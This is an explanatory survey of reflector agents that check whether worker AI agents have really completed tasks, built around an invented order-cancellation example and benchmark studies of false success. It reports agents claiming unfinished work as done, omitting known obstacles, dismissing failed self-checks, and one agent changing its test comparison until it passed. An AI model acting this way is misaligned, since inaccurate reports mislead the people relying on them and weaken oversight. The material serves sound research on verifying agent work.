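# Reflector agents that check whether a worker agent has completed its task

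## Workers, reflectors and the environment

An AI agent is a language model with tools for acting on something outside itself. Some agents run commands and edit files, and others click through websites or steer a robot's arm. A person sets the task in ordinary language, and the agent works on it over many steps, then reports what it has done. Sometimes the agent reports that the task is complete when it is not, an error called false success. One remedy is a second agent that checks the work before anyone relies on it.

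The worker is the agent that carries out the task and reports on it. The reflector is a second agent that checks the worker's report and can inspect the results directly. The environment is whatever the worker acts on, such as a database, a file system, a computer screen or a room. Papers use other names for the reflector, including critic, verifier, evaluator and finish gate.

### How a worker runs

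A language model only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, turns some of that text into action. Bolin (2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's software agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness sends the model the user's request together with instructions and a list of available tools. The model answers with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running the command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to everything it has sent so far, and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat for hundreds of calls.

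A tool's output is called an observation, and the growing record of actions and observations is the log (also called a trajectory, trace or transcript). *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an early form of this loop. At step *t*, the model chooses its next action *a*ₜ based on the context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), which contains every observation and action so far. Yao and colleagues added "thoughts", such as a plan or a note on progress, to the actions that affect the environment. A thought lengthens the context but does not affect the environment, so it produces no observation.

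Declaring a task finished is more like a thought than an action. In one version of ReAct, the model could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase in an article, or finish with an answer, and finishing only stopped the loop. Codex stops when the model writes to the user instead of requesting a tool. Bolin's example of such a message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". Any such message ends the turn, even if the file is missing, because no step in the basic loop compares the message with what is on disk.

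A worker's declaration that it has completed its task may well be true, since the model writes it with the observations in its context. On a long task, however, the context may contain only some of them. When the log outgrows the context window, Codex replaces it with a summary, and the worker then writes its final report partly from that summary. A harness that keeps the full log elsewhere can give a reflector material that the worker no longer has.

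Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent may end the transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, attributes many premature reports of success to agents that confuse the two and mistake their own "done" signal for a change in the application.

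### An invented example: order 1182

An invented example shows most of the difficulties. A shop asks its customer-service agent, the worker, to cancel order 1182 and refund the customer $245. The worker reads the order and sends a refund request for $245, and the payment system returns "accepted for processing". The worker never sends a cancellation, but its final report to the shop is "cancelled and refunded".

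Neither claim in the worker's report is justified. The worker said "cancelled" but never sent a cancellation request. It said "refunded" after sending a refund request and getting a friendly reply, but that reply shows only that the payment system received the request. The money may arrive in three days, or the bank may decline the transfer tonight. A person skimming the log would see the refund request and the positive reply, and could easily miss that there was no cancellation request.

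### The reflector's procedure

*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that do office and software work, notes that verification can happen during execution, by the agent itself, or afterwards, by the requester or a benchmark. A reflector checks the work between these two stages, after the worker has reported and before the requester has acted on the report. The reflector's full procedure has five steps.

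1. Derive the postconditions. A postcondition is a statement about the environment that must be true if the worker has completed the task. For order 1182 there are at least two: the order's status is "cancelled", and the customer has a refund of $245 for that order. The reflector takes these from the shop's request, since the worker's report would supply only what the worker happened to think of.
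2. Trace each claim in the report to the log. For "cancelled" the reflector looks for a cancellation request and a reply to it, and finds neither. For "refunded" it finds a request and the reply "accepted for processing", which supports a weaker claim than the one the worker made.
3. Re-query the environment. The reflector opens the order record and the payment record itself and reads their present state.
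4. Give a verdict with evidence. "Incomplete" alone is of little use to anyone. A useful verdict names the postcondition that fails and the record that shows it, here an order that is still open.
5. Return the work or accept it. If the reflector rejects the report, the worker gets the verdict and tries to close the gap. If it accepts, the report goes to the shop.

The procedure includes both tracing and re-querying because tracing shows whether the worker did what it claimed, while re-querying shows whether the task is done. If a human colleague had cancelled order 1182 by hand a minute earlier, the re-query would find the order cancelled, as the shop wanted, but the worker's claim to have cancelled it would be false. An automatic process could also reopen the order after the worker cancelled it. The log would then support the worker's claim, but the task would not be done.

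The reflector can make two kinds of error. False acceptance means passing incomplete work, in which case the shop ships goods to a customer who no longer wants them. False rejection means refusing work that is complete. This can also cause harm, because a worker that is told its refund is missing may well send another $245.

Published systems tend to implement only some of the five steps. According to the survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), any verification needs two inputs: evidence about the result of an action, and a statement of the expected result that comes from a separate source. These correspond roughly to the re-query and the postconditions. Seong, Yin and colleagues (2026) come closer to covering all five steps in *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*. They define a task as a pair (*I*, *S*), where *I* is the instruction and *S* = {*s*₁, …, *s*ₘ} is a checklist of verifiable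 conditions. Their evaluator compares the worker's observations with the actual state of the environment, to catch cases where the worker misread or imagined what it saw, and then passes or fails each condition. Their design differs from the five steps in that the checklist comes with the task, so the evaluator does not have to derive it, and the evaluator's findings go to a third agent that rewrites the worker's harness for the next attempt. They present no experiments, so how well the design works is unknown.

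*StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate computers, uses a "finish gate" that checks the work without seeing the log. When the worker tries to finish, the gate receives only the original instruction and access to the machine, including a shell, the files and the structure of open web pages. It must find the file or record named in the instruction and check the result there, but it cannot edit anything. If it rejects the work, it names the gap and the worker goes back to fix it, for up to three rounds. On order 1182, such a gate would find that the order was still open without learning that the worker had described it as cancelled.

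### How the role developed

The idea of a reflecting component comes from research on agents that learn from their own failures. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) uses three models. An Actor attempts the task, an Evaluator scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model reads the failed attempt and its score and writes down in plain language what went wrong. The Actor receives these notes on its next trial, usually limited to the last one to three. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation (chilling a tomato in the fridge, for example), an agent using this method completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 consecutive trials. Shinn and colleagues found that when runs without reflection failed, it was often because the agent believed it was holding an object it did not have and based a long series of actions on that belief.

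That mistake closely resembles false success, but Reflexion's agents mostly had help detecting failure. ALFWorld signals when a task is complete, and in the question-answering experiments the harness compared each answer with the correct one. In the ALFWorld version that did best, a simple rule triggered reflection when the agent had repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or had taken more than 30 actions. The reflecting model then explained the failure and suggested a better attempt, and the environment returned to its starting state. A shop's order system gives no such completion signal, and a refund issued in one trial remains in place when the next begins.

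In 2024 the component moved inside the run. Lutz, Bohra and colleagues (2024), in *WILBUR*, built a web agent whose reflector judges every action just after the agent has taken it. They write this as

*v*, *φ*, *p*′ = Reflect(*o*, *o*′, *a*, *p*, *g*)

where *o* and *o*′ are the page before and after the action *a*, *p* is the planned step and *g* the goal. The reflector returns a verdict *v* (finish, continue or backtrack), feedback *φ* and a next step *p*′. A rule first checks whether the page changed at all, which catches clicks on disabled buttons, and a language model then judges whether the new page fits the plan. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 goals on real websites, backtracking together with a check for loops improved results by 6% over an agent that could only retry. Lutz and colleagues are explicit about what their agent cannot see. The state of a website includes its backend,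 meaning the servers and databases behind the page, and the agent has access only to the address, the visible page and the text it has already extracted.

*Agent S* (Agashe, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a desktop agent with a "Trajectory Reflector" that observes the whole episode and gives the worker advice, mainly to keep it from repeating itself. The worker alone decides when a subtask is complete. It then issues a special action, DONE, and the system saves a summary of the run as a successful experience for later tasks. A mistaken DONE can therefore harm later tasks too, because the worker may retrieve the faulty run and copy it.

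Two systems for operating phones refined the role in 2025. In *Mobile-Agent-v3* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the worker states what it intends an action to achieve, and the Reflector compares that intention with the change from one screen to the next. The Reflector marks the step as a success or a failure and sends an explanation to a planning agent. Ye and colleagues noticed that the Reflector's verdicts were mostly positive and rebalanced its training data to contain equal numbers of positive and negative verdicts. A high share of positive verdicts does not by itself prove leniency, since most single steps may be correct. *MobileUse* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of its own worker's steps were correct.

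MobileUse has three reflectors, one each for single actions, short sequences of actions and the whole task. The whole-task reflector, called the Global Reflector, is the closest precursor to the final check in the five-step procedure. The harness calls it only when the worker issues the action "terminate". It then reads the action history and at most the last four screenshots, decides whether the worker has fulfilled the instruction, and sends unfinished work back with feedback.

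Some recent systems still check the work step by step. The Reflector in *OpAgent* (2026), a web agent, judges the change of state after each action. *MALLVi* (Taji, Mahdinezhad Kashani and colleagues, 2026) uses a Reflector with a robot arm. After each subtask, a model that can interpret images checks the scene and triggers another attempt if, say, a block is not where it should be. Across eight real-world tasks with 20 repetitions each, the full system succeeded about 87% of the time on average, compared with about 61% without the Reflector. The difference includes the benefit of the retries that the Reflector triggers, so it does not measure the accuracy of its judgments.

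### Reading and querying

Many of these components read only what the harness gives them, usually a log, a few screenshots or a pair of pages. This is enough to catch some errors. A reflector like MobileUse's, given the history of order 1182, could see that it contains no cancellation and send the work back. But it could not tell from that history whether the refund was paid, because the last observation about the refund is "accepted for processing".

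*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) records a case in which a verifier had to check the computer directly to judge a worker's claim. The worker had been asked to turn on "Do Not Disturb" in Ubuntu and claimed to have done so. The verifier found nothing decisive in the worker's screenshots, so it took a new one and noticed a notification still on the desktop, which made the claim doubtful. It then ran several shell commands to check the setting and concluded with high confidence that the worker had failed.

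A reflector may need to use an interactive product to tell whether it works. In a 2026 post on harness design, Anthropic described an application for making video games that a single agent had built without a separate evaluator. The game characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to input. A reflector that saw only a screenshot would probably have missed the fault. Anthropic's fuller design added an evaluator that clicks through the running application as a user would and tests its database.

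From here on, "reflector" on its own means an agent with this ability to query the environment. Reflectors differ in what they check. The verifier in *Task-State Governance* takes fresh screenshots and judges what the application displays, while the gate in StateAct checks the saved file or the backend. For order 1182, the page might show the word "cancelled" even though the warehouse will still ship the order, and a check of the backend could reveal this.

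## How often agents report unfinished tasks as done

Whether a reflector is worth running depends partly on how often workers falsely claim success. Researchers measure this by having a program check the environment and comparing the result, which the worker never sees, with the worker's final report. They can count false claims as a share of failed runs or of all runs, and the choice greatly changes the figure. The first measures how often a worker claims success after failing, and the second measures how often the person who set the task receives a false report.

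### Customer-service agents

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted false successes in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. In each run, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. The worker talks with this customer and uses tools to read and edit the company's records. A program then compares the final records with those the task requires. The runs came from the benchmark's public leaderboard and involved eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

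The workers failed 1,730 of these runs, and Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the worker's last message. Phrases like "has been processed" or "you're all set" counted as claims of completion, while "I'm unable to" or a transfer to a human counted as an admission of failure. Advani classed 616 of the failures (36%) as false successes because the last message claimed completion and didn't admit failure. Another 753 (44%) were honest failures, in which the message only admitted failure. The other 361 were ambiguous because the message did both or neither.

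Matching phrases is a crude way to find false claims. For example, if a worker cancels one order, forgets a second, and truthfully reports the first cancellation, the rule would count the run as a false success. Such errors are probably uncommon, because human annotators read 200 of the failures in full and agreed with the rule on 91.5% of them. But the annotators did not look at the ambiguous runs, and some of those may also be false successes.

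False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline domain and 48% in retail, or roughly one in ten of all runs in each domain. In telecom they made up only 3% of failures. GPT-5.2 falsely claimed completion in 13% of its failures, the two Claude models in 30–35%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%.

### Agents that operate apps

Advani's second set of runs uses AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. The worker calls the apps through code and finishes by writing a status, "success" or "fail", to a database. Test programs then check whether the apps are in the right state. A run is a false success if the status is "success" but the tests fail, so identifying one does not depend on wording.

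Of the 1,879 failed runs that had a status, 1,425 (75.8%) ended with the status "success". The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which date from around 2024, so the figure cannot be used as an estimate for current worker agents.

The figure also covers only two of the four agent designs in the published data. The other two wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail". Advani left them out because a status that never varies carries no information about the task. A status field can look like a self-assessment even when the worker always fills it in the same way.

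### Newer agents

More recent models still falsely claim to have finished tasks. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra, control of simulated robot arms and set them 30 tasks, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi or inserting a graphics card. A run ends only when the worker declares the task complete, gives up, or runs out of time or turns. A separate program scores the physical result without telling the worker.

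Claude Code declared its task complete in 94.6% of runs, and 26.0% of those declarations were false. Codex did so in 91.8% of runs, and 21.8% of its declarations were false. When a run failed, Claude Code still declared the task complete 82.1% of the time and Codex 70.9%. Bai and colleagues call these false declarations "illusory completion".

| Benchmark and worker | False successes among failed runs | False successes among all runs |
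|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline (eight models) | 45% | about 10% |
| tau2-bench, retail (eight models) | 48% | about 11% |
| tau2-bench, telecom (eight models) | 3% | about 0.4% |
| AppWorld (2024 models, two designs) | 75.8% of those with a status | about 41% |
| RUIBench, Claude Code | 82.1% | about 25% |
| RUIBench, Codex | 70.9% | about 20% |

The last column is calculated from the published counts and rates. The tasks and scoring methods differ too much for the table to show which workers are more honest, but it does show that the two measures can diverge. They can even move in opposite directions, as they did in another of Bai and colleagues' experiments, where Claude Code controlled the arm either one action at a time or by writing short programs of several actions. With programs, the share of failures it reported as complete rose from 71.1% to 86.4%, but it failed less often,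 so false claims fell from 30% of all runs to about 21%.

A report can also mislead by leaving something out. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. In OpenAI's own safety tests, both models scored much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Early users also complained of premature task completion, though OpenAI believes that some of them had missed last-minute improvements to the models (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

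A reflector that only checks a worker's claims can miss omissions. Suppose the worker on order 1182 cancels the order, finds the payment system offline, and reports "I have cancelled the order". The statement is true and matches the log. Only a reflector that checks the work against the shop's request would notice that nobody has refunded the $245.

### Why workers make false claims

In many of the false successes on AppWorld, the worker read the state of the apps, changed nothing, and then claimed to be done. Advani trained a classifier on the sequence of app calls to see what distinguished false successes from honest failures. Repeated reading was the strongest sign of a false success, such as fetching the same list of payments several times before writing "success". Workers that admitted failure had more often tried to make a change and retried it, for example by placing an Amazon order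 two or three times.

False claims were also more common on tasks that involved writing little data. They made up 94.5% of the failures with a status on Spotify tasks and 65.2% on Amazon tasks, where the worker usually has to place an order or make a payment. The rate was 88.2% on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, workers that falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. On the hardest tasks, the averages were 51 and 34. So some workers seem to stop too early, while others search for a long time and then falsely claim success.

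Reasoning at length before answering does not always prevent false reports of success. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which is trained to reason this way, had the highest rate of false success on tau2-bench. Advani read its reasoning and found that it did not check the records. It produced arguments that the requested action should have worked, and then reported to the customer that it had. The reasoning in its false successes averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for the other models. This is evidence about only one model, and GPT-5.2's much lower rate shows that capable workers do not necessarily make false claims this often.

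In RUIBench, workers often claimed success despite having evidence of failure. For false claims from 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues showed a judge that had taken no part in the run only the final camera images the worker had already received. The judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims as failures and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model in a new context, so a lack of visual ability cannot explain most of the errors. The workers also made most of their false claims without looking again (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex). In one run on a real robot, Claude Code wrote a program that placed three dominoes, did not check their spacing, and declared the task complete.

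These recognition rates cover only false claims. A judge that called every run a failure would score 100%, so the rates do not measure how often the fresh judge would reject finished work.

#### Finishing and knowing that one has finished

A worker can also finish a task without noticing. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, built a benchmark called VIGIL to measure this separately. It places a model in a simulated house, where the model sees only what a camera at its own position would see. Nothing tells it whether an action has worked. It has a limited number of steps and must end each episode with a report, which may be "success" or "fail" or, if the task was to find out whether a lamp is on, "on" or "off". Each episode then gets two scores:

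*W* = 1 if the final state of the house satisfies the goal, and 0 otherwise

*B* = 1 if *W* = 1, the last action is a report, and the report matches the final state, and 0 otherwise

The average of *W* − *B* is the share of episodes in which the model reached the goal but did not report it correctly. Two models with almost the same *W* can differ greatly in *B*. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4% of the 1,000 episodes, and both reached it and reported correctly in 37.1%. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 39.9%, but both reached it and reported correctly in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 episodes in which InternVL reached the goal, it never sent a report and mostly kept moving around the house until its steps ran out.

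Other models made the opposite error. GPT-5.4 sent a false report in 54.0% of episodes and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.9%. Claude Sonnet 4's gap between *W* and *B* was still only 4.1 points because the model rarely reached the goal, so a small gap does not show that a model reports reliably.

Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, 65–88% of false reports of success came when the model had made no progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to the target nor changed any relevant object. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may misjudge the state of the house, or may end episodes with "success" by default, whatever it has seen. The model's behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is right, but the two AppWorld designs that never wrote "fail" seem to fit the second.

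In some tasks, the model only had to look at an object and report its state. On these tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on *W* and 72.0% on *B*, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 73.6% and 45.6%. Mistakes in moving objects cannot account for the difference between *W* and *B*, because the model did not have to change anything.

#### Better information about single actions

If workers misreport because they do not know that an action failed, telling them should help. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding two signals, one for an object that was out of reach and one for a blocked path. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 13.9 points on *W* and 13.0 on *B*, so it finished more tasks and reported nearly all of the additional ones correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 became more cautious but not much more accurate. Its false reports fell by 23.0 points and episodes without any report rose by 8.5 points, while *B* rose by only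 0.9.

Bai and colleagues tried a similar remedy on Claude Code. They added automatic checks after each grasp and placement, which agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time. Reporting failed actions to the worker lowered the share of failed tasks that it claimed were complete from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries lowered it to 75.0%, but the success rate was no better than without checks, and only 2 of 32 retries recovered a failed grasp. With 60 episodes in each condition, chance could account for some of these differences. False claims can remain because the checks cover individual actions, and a robot can grasp and place every block successfully but still build the wrong house.

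### What a judge can tell from the transcript

The cheapest way to check a worker's report is to have a language model read the transcript, without access to the environment. Advani tested five such judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on a sample of 295 tau2-bench transcripts. Each judge labeled the task "completed" or "not completed" and gave its confidence from 0 to 1. Advani converted each answer into a suspicion score, so "completed" with confidence 0.9 became 0.1, and "not completed" with the same confidence became 0.9.

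Advani used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the scores separate false successes from real ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. A judge that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

The highest score was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it judged the transcript without its last message. Advani also tested judges with the whole transcript, with only the customer's requests and the tools' outputs, with a checklist of criteria, and with an instruction to go through the run turn by turn. Three of the judges also received the benchmark's own specification of the task, including the actions that the worker should have taken. This did not help, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632 with it.

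Advani attributes the poor results mainly to confident closing language. On average, three of the judges gave transcripts in which the worker claimed completion a suspicion score 0.27 to 0.36 lower than those in which it admitted failure, whatever the actual outcome, so a false "your refund has been processed" tends to pass. But confident language can only be part of the explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still not much better than chance as a judge without it. Removing the last message raised its score from 0.576 to 0.640, and removing everything the worker had written raised it to 0.605.

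The transcripts did contain useful signs of failure. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs, trained on labelled runs, reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. It learned patterns of wording and tool use specific to each domain, and its score fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. It can flag runs for a person to inspect, but it cannot check whether a particular refund exists.

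Two of Advani's other comparisons are weaker than they look. In the first, the classifier and the best judge may each flag a tenth of all transcripts, and the classifier catches 72% of false successes while the judge catches 13%. But the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the transcripts in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. A judge that flags a tenth of such a sample could catch at most about 22% of them. In the second comparison, on AppWorld, the best judge reached an AUROC of only 0.54. Advani compared false successes with honest failures and asked the judges whether the worker had completed its task. The right answer was "no" every time, so a perfect judge would have scored about 0.5. The tau2-bench scores do not have this problem and are better evidence that reading a transcript is a poor way to catch false success.

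These judges could not open the order or payment records. Advani concludes that large improvements would probably require comparing the run directly with the environment. RUIBench also suggests this, since its fresh judge saw images of the physical result.

### When the customer can check too

The rate of false success may be low in telecom because the simulated customer can often check the result directly. Many telecom tasks involve fixing the customer's device, so a customer whose phone still has no connection can tell the worker before the conversation ends. In the airline and retail domains, only the worker can change the records, and the customer has to rely on the worker's account of what happened.

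Of the 442 failures in telecom, only 15 (3%) were false successes, while 79% were honest failures and 18% were ambiguous. The ambiguous runs do not explain the difference from the other domains. Even if all of them were false successes, the rate would be 21%, less than half the rate in retail.

Advani does not treat this as proof that the customer's check prevents false claims. The benchmark has only one domain of this kind, with very few false successes, and telecom tasks differ from airline and retail tasks in other ways. For example, workers failed 11% of the telecom runs, compared with 22% in each of the other two domains. The customer's check may have helped them finish, or the tasks may have been easier. A stronger test would give the same worker the same tasks with and without an independent check.

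## Deciding what must be true for the task to count as done

Most instructions have no test as obvious as checking whether a phone has a connection. "Cancel order 1182 and refund the customer $245" doesn't specify which account should receive the money or what should happen to the customer's other orders. In ordinary use, nobody supplies a checklist like the one Seong and colleagues assume, so the reflector has to write the postconditions itself.

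### Postconditions as predicates

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, define a postcondition formally. They describe a tool call by the action *a*, the response *r* that the worker receives, and the states of the environment before and after the action, *S* and *S*′. A postcondition is a yes-or-no function (a predicate) of the later state:

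*C*(*S*′) ∈ {0, 1}

*C*(*S*′) is 1 if and only if *S*′ contains all the intended effects of the action, fully and correctly. The definition does not include the response *r*, so a reply such as "accepted for processing" does not affect *C*(*S*′).

In one of their two test tasks, the worker has to enter an invoice in a table. The postcondition has three parts:

*C*(*S*′) = [the row exists] ∧ [its invoice number is the requested one] ∧ [its amount is the requested one]

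The symbol ∧ means "and", so one false part makes the whole postcondition false. Suppose the service fails halfway and leaves a row with an invoice number but no amount. A check that only looks for a row would pass this partial success, and the service may even have returned its normal success code.

This postcondition is still too weak to catch duplicates. Mansoor and colleagues ran an agent in a simulated environment that injected faults such as timeouts and partial writes. One version of the agent retried after every error without first checking the records. Over 25 runs of the invoice task at the highest fault level, it met the postconditions in 96% of runs and repeated a one-time action in 76%, so at least 72% of runs counted as successes despite a duplicate. An extra invoice row may do little harm, but issuing the refund twice would cost the shop $245.

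Checking the postcondition before each retry cut duplicates to 20% in one task. In the other, where the worker had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, it cut duplicates from 72% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 100%. The check could also return "unknown", since some changes become visible only after a delay. Mansoor and colleagues wrote these postconditions by hand. They point out that software cannot infer a postcondition from the tool call alone, because doing so requires domain knowledge.

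### Four conditions for order 1182

The shop's request gives two postconditions for order 1182, the cancellation and the refund. A careful reflector would make the second more exact and add two more, which makes four:

1. The status of order 1182 is "cancelled".
2. Exactly one refund of $245 exists for that order.
3. The refund goes to the card that the customer paid with.
4. No other order has changed.

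The shop would take the "exactly one" condition for granted. The requirement to refund the original card comes from the shop's refund policy, so a reflector that has only the request could miss it and accept a refund paid as store credit. Hardly anyone would think to write down that the other orders should stay unchanged.

*Task-State Governance* makes this kind of condition part of the definition of a finished task. Its example is a request to postpone a project briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement must change, but a flight that someone has already booked must not. Let *D* be the desired state, *P* the facts to preserve and *O* the state that the verifier observes. Then

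the task is complete ⇔ (*O* ⊨ *D*) ∧ (*O* ⊨ *P*)

where ⊨ means "satisfies". The requirement that *O* satisfy *P* is called non-interference.

The final state alone may not be enough to check non-interference. If order 1183 is now cancelled, its record may not show whether it was already cancelled before the worker started. The reflector needs a copy of the records from before the run, which makes this postcondition a predicate on both *S* and *S*′. The postcondition must also limit which changes count, because other customers place and change orders during the run. In a busy shop, "no other order has changed" would often be false even if the worker made no mistake. The reflector could compare only this customer's orders, or use the log to see which records the worker touched. The verifier in *Task-State Governance* compares only facts that someone has listed and that the application displays,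 so it can miss a side effect that nobody anticipated.

A worker that does nothing satisfies non-interference. It may even seem to have produced the desired result if the environment already contains something similar, such as a $245 refund from an earlier return. To prevent this, *Task-State Governance* requires a "visible witness", meaning evidence that the worker made the intended change. For order 1182, this could be a refund record that is missing from the earlier copy. But strictly requiring a witness can cause false rejections, for example if a colleague has already cancelled the order by hand. A witness therefore makes more sense for something that has to be new, like the refund, than for a status that only has to be correct.

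The system built on these ideas met every applicable requirement in 21 of 36 test tasks. The same model met them in 18 when it operated the screen without a plan and in 17 when it first wrote one. A three-task lead is too small to rule out chance, and the full system differed from the others in more than its checks. The full system took about 2.2 times as long as the agent without a plan. The simpler agents' errors are more informative than the scores. The agent without a plan often stopped before a web page had saved its changes. The planning agent altered neighbouring form fields when it revised its plan, and a reflector that checked only the requested field would have missed this.

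Postconditions can also go out of date during a run. The same benchmark tests whether the final state reflects the user's latest instruction and whether a withdrawn instruction has left any effects. If the shop writes during the run to say that the refund should be $200, a reflector that still checks for $245 will reject correct work.

### Agents that invent their own tests

Sometimes the instruction states clearly what must be true but provides no way to test it. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found many examples on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of hard command-line tasks with hidden tests. The model Kimi K3, running in the openJiuwen harness, failed 45 of 63 tasks. In 35 of those failures the agent wrote a final report, and every report stated that the agent had verified all the requirements.

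Because this review covered only failures, it cannot show how often a solution that passes the agent's own check is correct. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured this for ten models on an earlier version of the benchmark. They found the first complete solution in each run, rebuilt the environment as it stood at that point, and applied the official test. On average, the agents checked their solutions 99.5% of the time, but the checks caught only 61.4% of the wrong ones. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time, so failing a check is strong evidence of a fault. Passing one is weak evidence that the work is done, because only 51.5% of the solutions that passed were correct.

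Li and colleagues attribute the false reports to the missing criterion. None of the harnesses they studied shows the agent the official tests, so the agent has to make up its own. In three of the 35 cases, the agent's own check revealed a discrepancy and the agent explained it away. In one case it put the discrepancy down to a defect in its test program, in another it decided that an earlier fix covered the problem, and in the third it decided that the original software had always behaved that way. Each time, the official tests failed on exactly the point the agent had dismissed.

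In another case the agent changed the comparison until it passed. The task was to design a chip for an 8-bit game console whose video output had to match a reference image pixel by pixel. The agent did not have the reference image, so it wrote its own model of the console and compared the chip's output with that. Genuine repairs reduced the mismatch more than a hundredfold but did not eliminate it. The agent then compared frame 40 of the chip's output with frame 60 of its own model, found no differences, and reported that the output was pixel-perfect. The official test found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong.

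The same model passed this task in a different harness. It again had to invent its own comparison, but it kept working on the design until the mismatch was gone. A self-made test can be good enough, as long as the agent does not change it to get a pass. A reflector could guard against this by writing down its postconditions, and how it will test them, before it reads the worker's report.

Telling the agent to check again did little. openJiuwen asks the model to re-check every requirement before it finishes, and it did so on 54 of the 63 tasks, but this request did not decide the outcome in any of the pairs of runs that Li and colleagues compared closely. On the console task, the agent spent seven more turns repeating the same faulty comparison. A visible criterion may help more. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), one judge had an error rate of 0.44 on a task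 with a hidden measure of success and 0.00 on a task with five visible requirements.

### Writing checks from the task statement

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested how well an agent can write the criterion in advance. In the Veritas harness, a coding agent receives a task statement and the initial environment, and writes a program that passes or fails other agents' attempts. It writes the program without seeing a correct solution or any attempt. This is close to the reflector's first step, although a reflector can adapt its checks to what it finds in the environment.

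Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent:

- The *evidence header* lists what the program will be able to read, such as the conversation and the database before and after the run. Where the database can settle a requirement, it overrides the conversation. If none of the evidence can settle a requirement, the agent must leave it unchecked and not invent a criterion.
- The *rule library* contains 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking that task statements often leave out. The agent searches it and uses only the rules that apply.
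- The *authoring principles* are nine short rules for writing checks. For example, the program must reject an attempt that does nothing, and each comparison should be the weakest one that still separates correct from wrong work.

One banking task shows the effect of the evidence header. The worker had to verify a customer's identity, and Zhang and colleagues removed the step that recorded the verification from an otherwise correct attempt. A program written by the ordinary coding agent still accepted the attempt because the customer had given a date of birth in the conversation. The program written with Veritas looked for the verification record in the database, found none, and rejected the attempt.

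In an airline task, a silver member wanted to use their full free baggage allowance. Without the additions, a coding agent (here Claude Code) saw that no existing bookings in the same fare class included a bag and concluded that the allowance was zero. Its program then rejected a correct booking with one free bag. With the additions, the agent found a rule that gave silver members two bags in a higher fare class and correctly inferred, partly by guessing, that this fare allowed one.

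Zhang and colleagues compared the programs' verdicts with those of the benchmarks' official tests, after removing tasks and attempts on which they had found the official tests unreliable. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of attempts on which the two verdicts agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A missing verdict counts as a wrong one. The table shows results for 58 tasks from tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Advani used.

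| Version of the harness | *κ* on tau2-bench |
|---|---|
| Veritas with all three additions | 0.787 |
| Without the evidence header | 0.726 |
| Without the rule library | 0.472 |
| Without the authoring principles | 0.250 |
| Ordinary coding agent, no additions | 0.563 |

Without the authoring principles, the agent wrote more assertions (individual checks), rejected more correct attempts, and did worse than with no additions. Knowing more requirements seems to have hurt because each one was another chance to write a check that was too strict. Zhang and colleagues ran each version once, and two identical runs with a different coding agent differed by 0.083, so the small drop without the evidence header could be chance. The other two drops are much larger. The effect also depends on the kind of task. On a benchmark of software repairs, removing the principles lowered *κ* by only 0.032.

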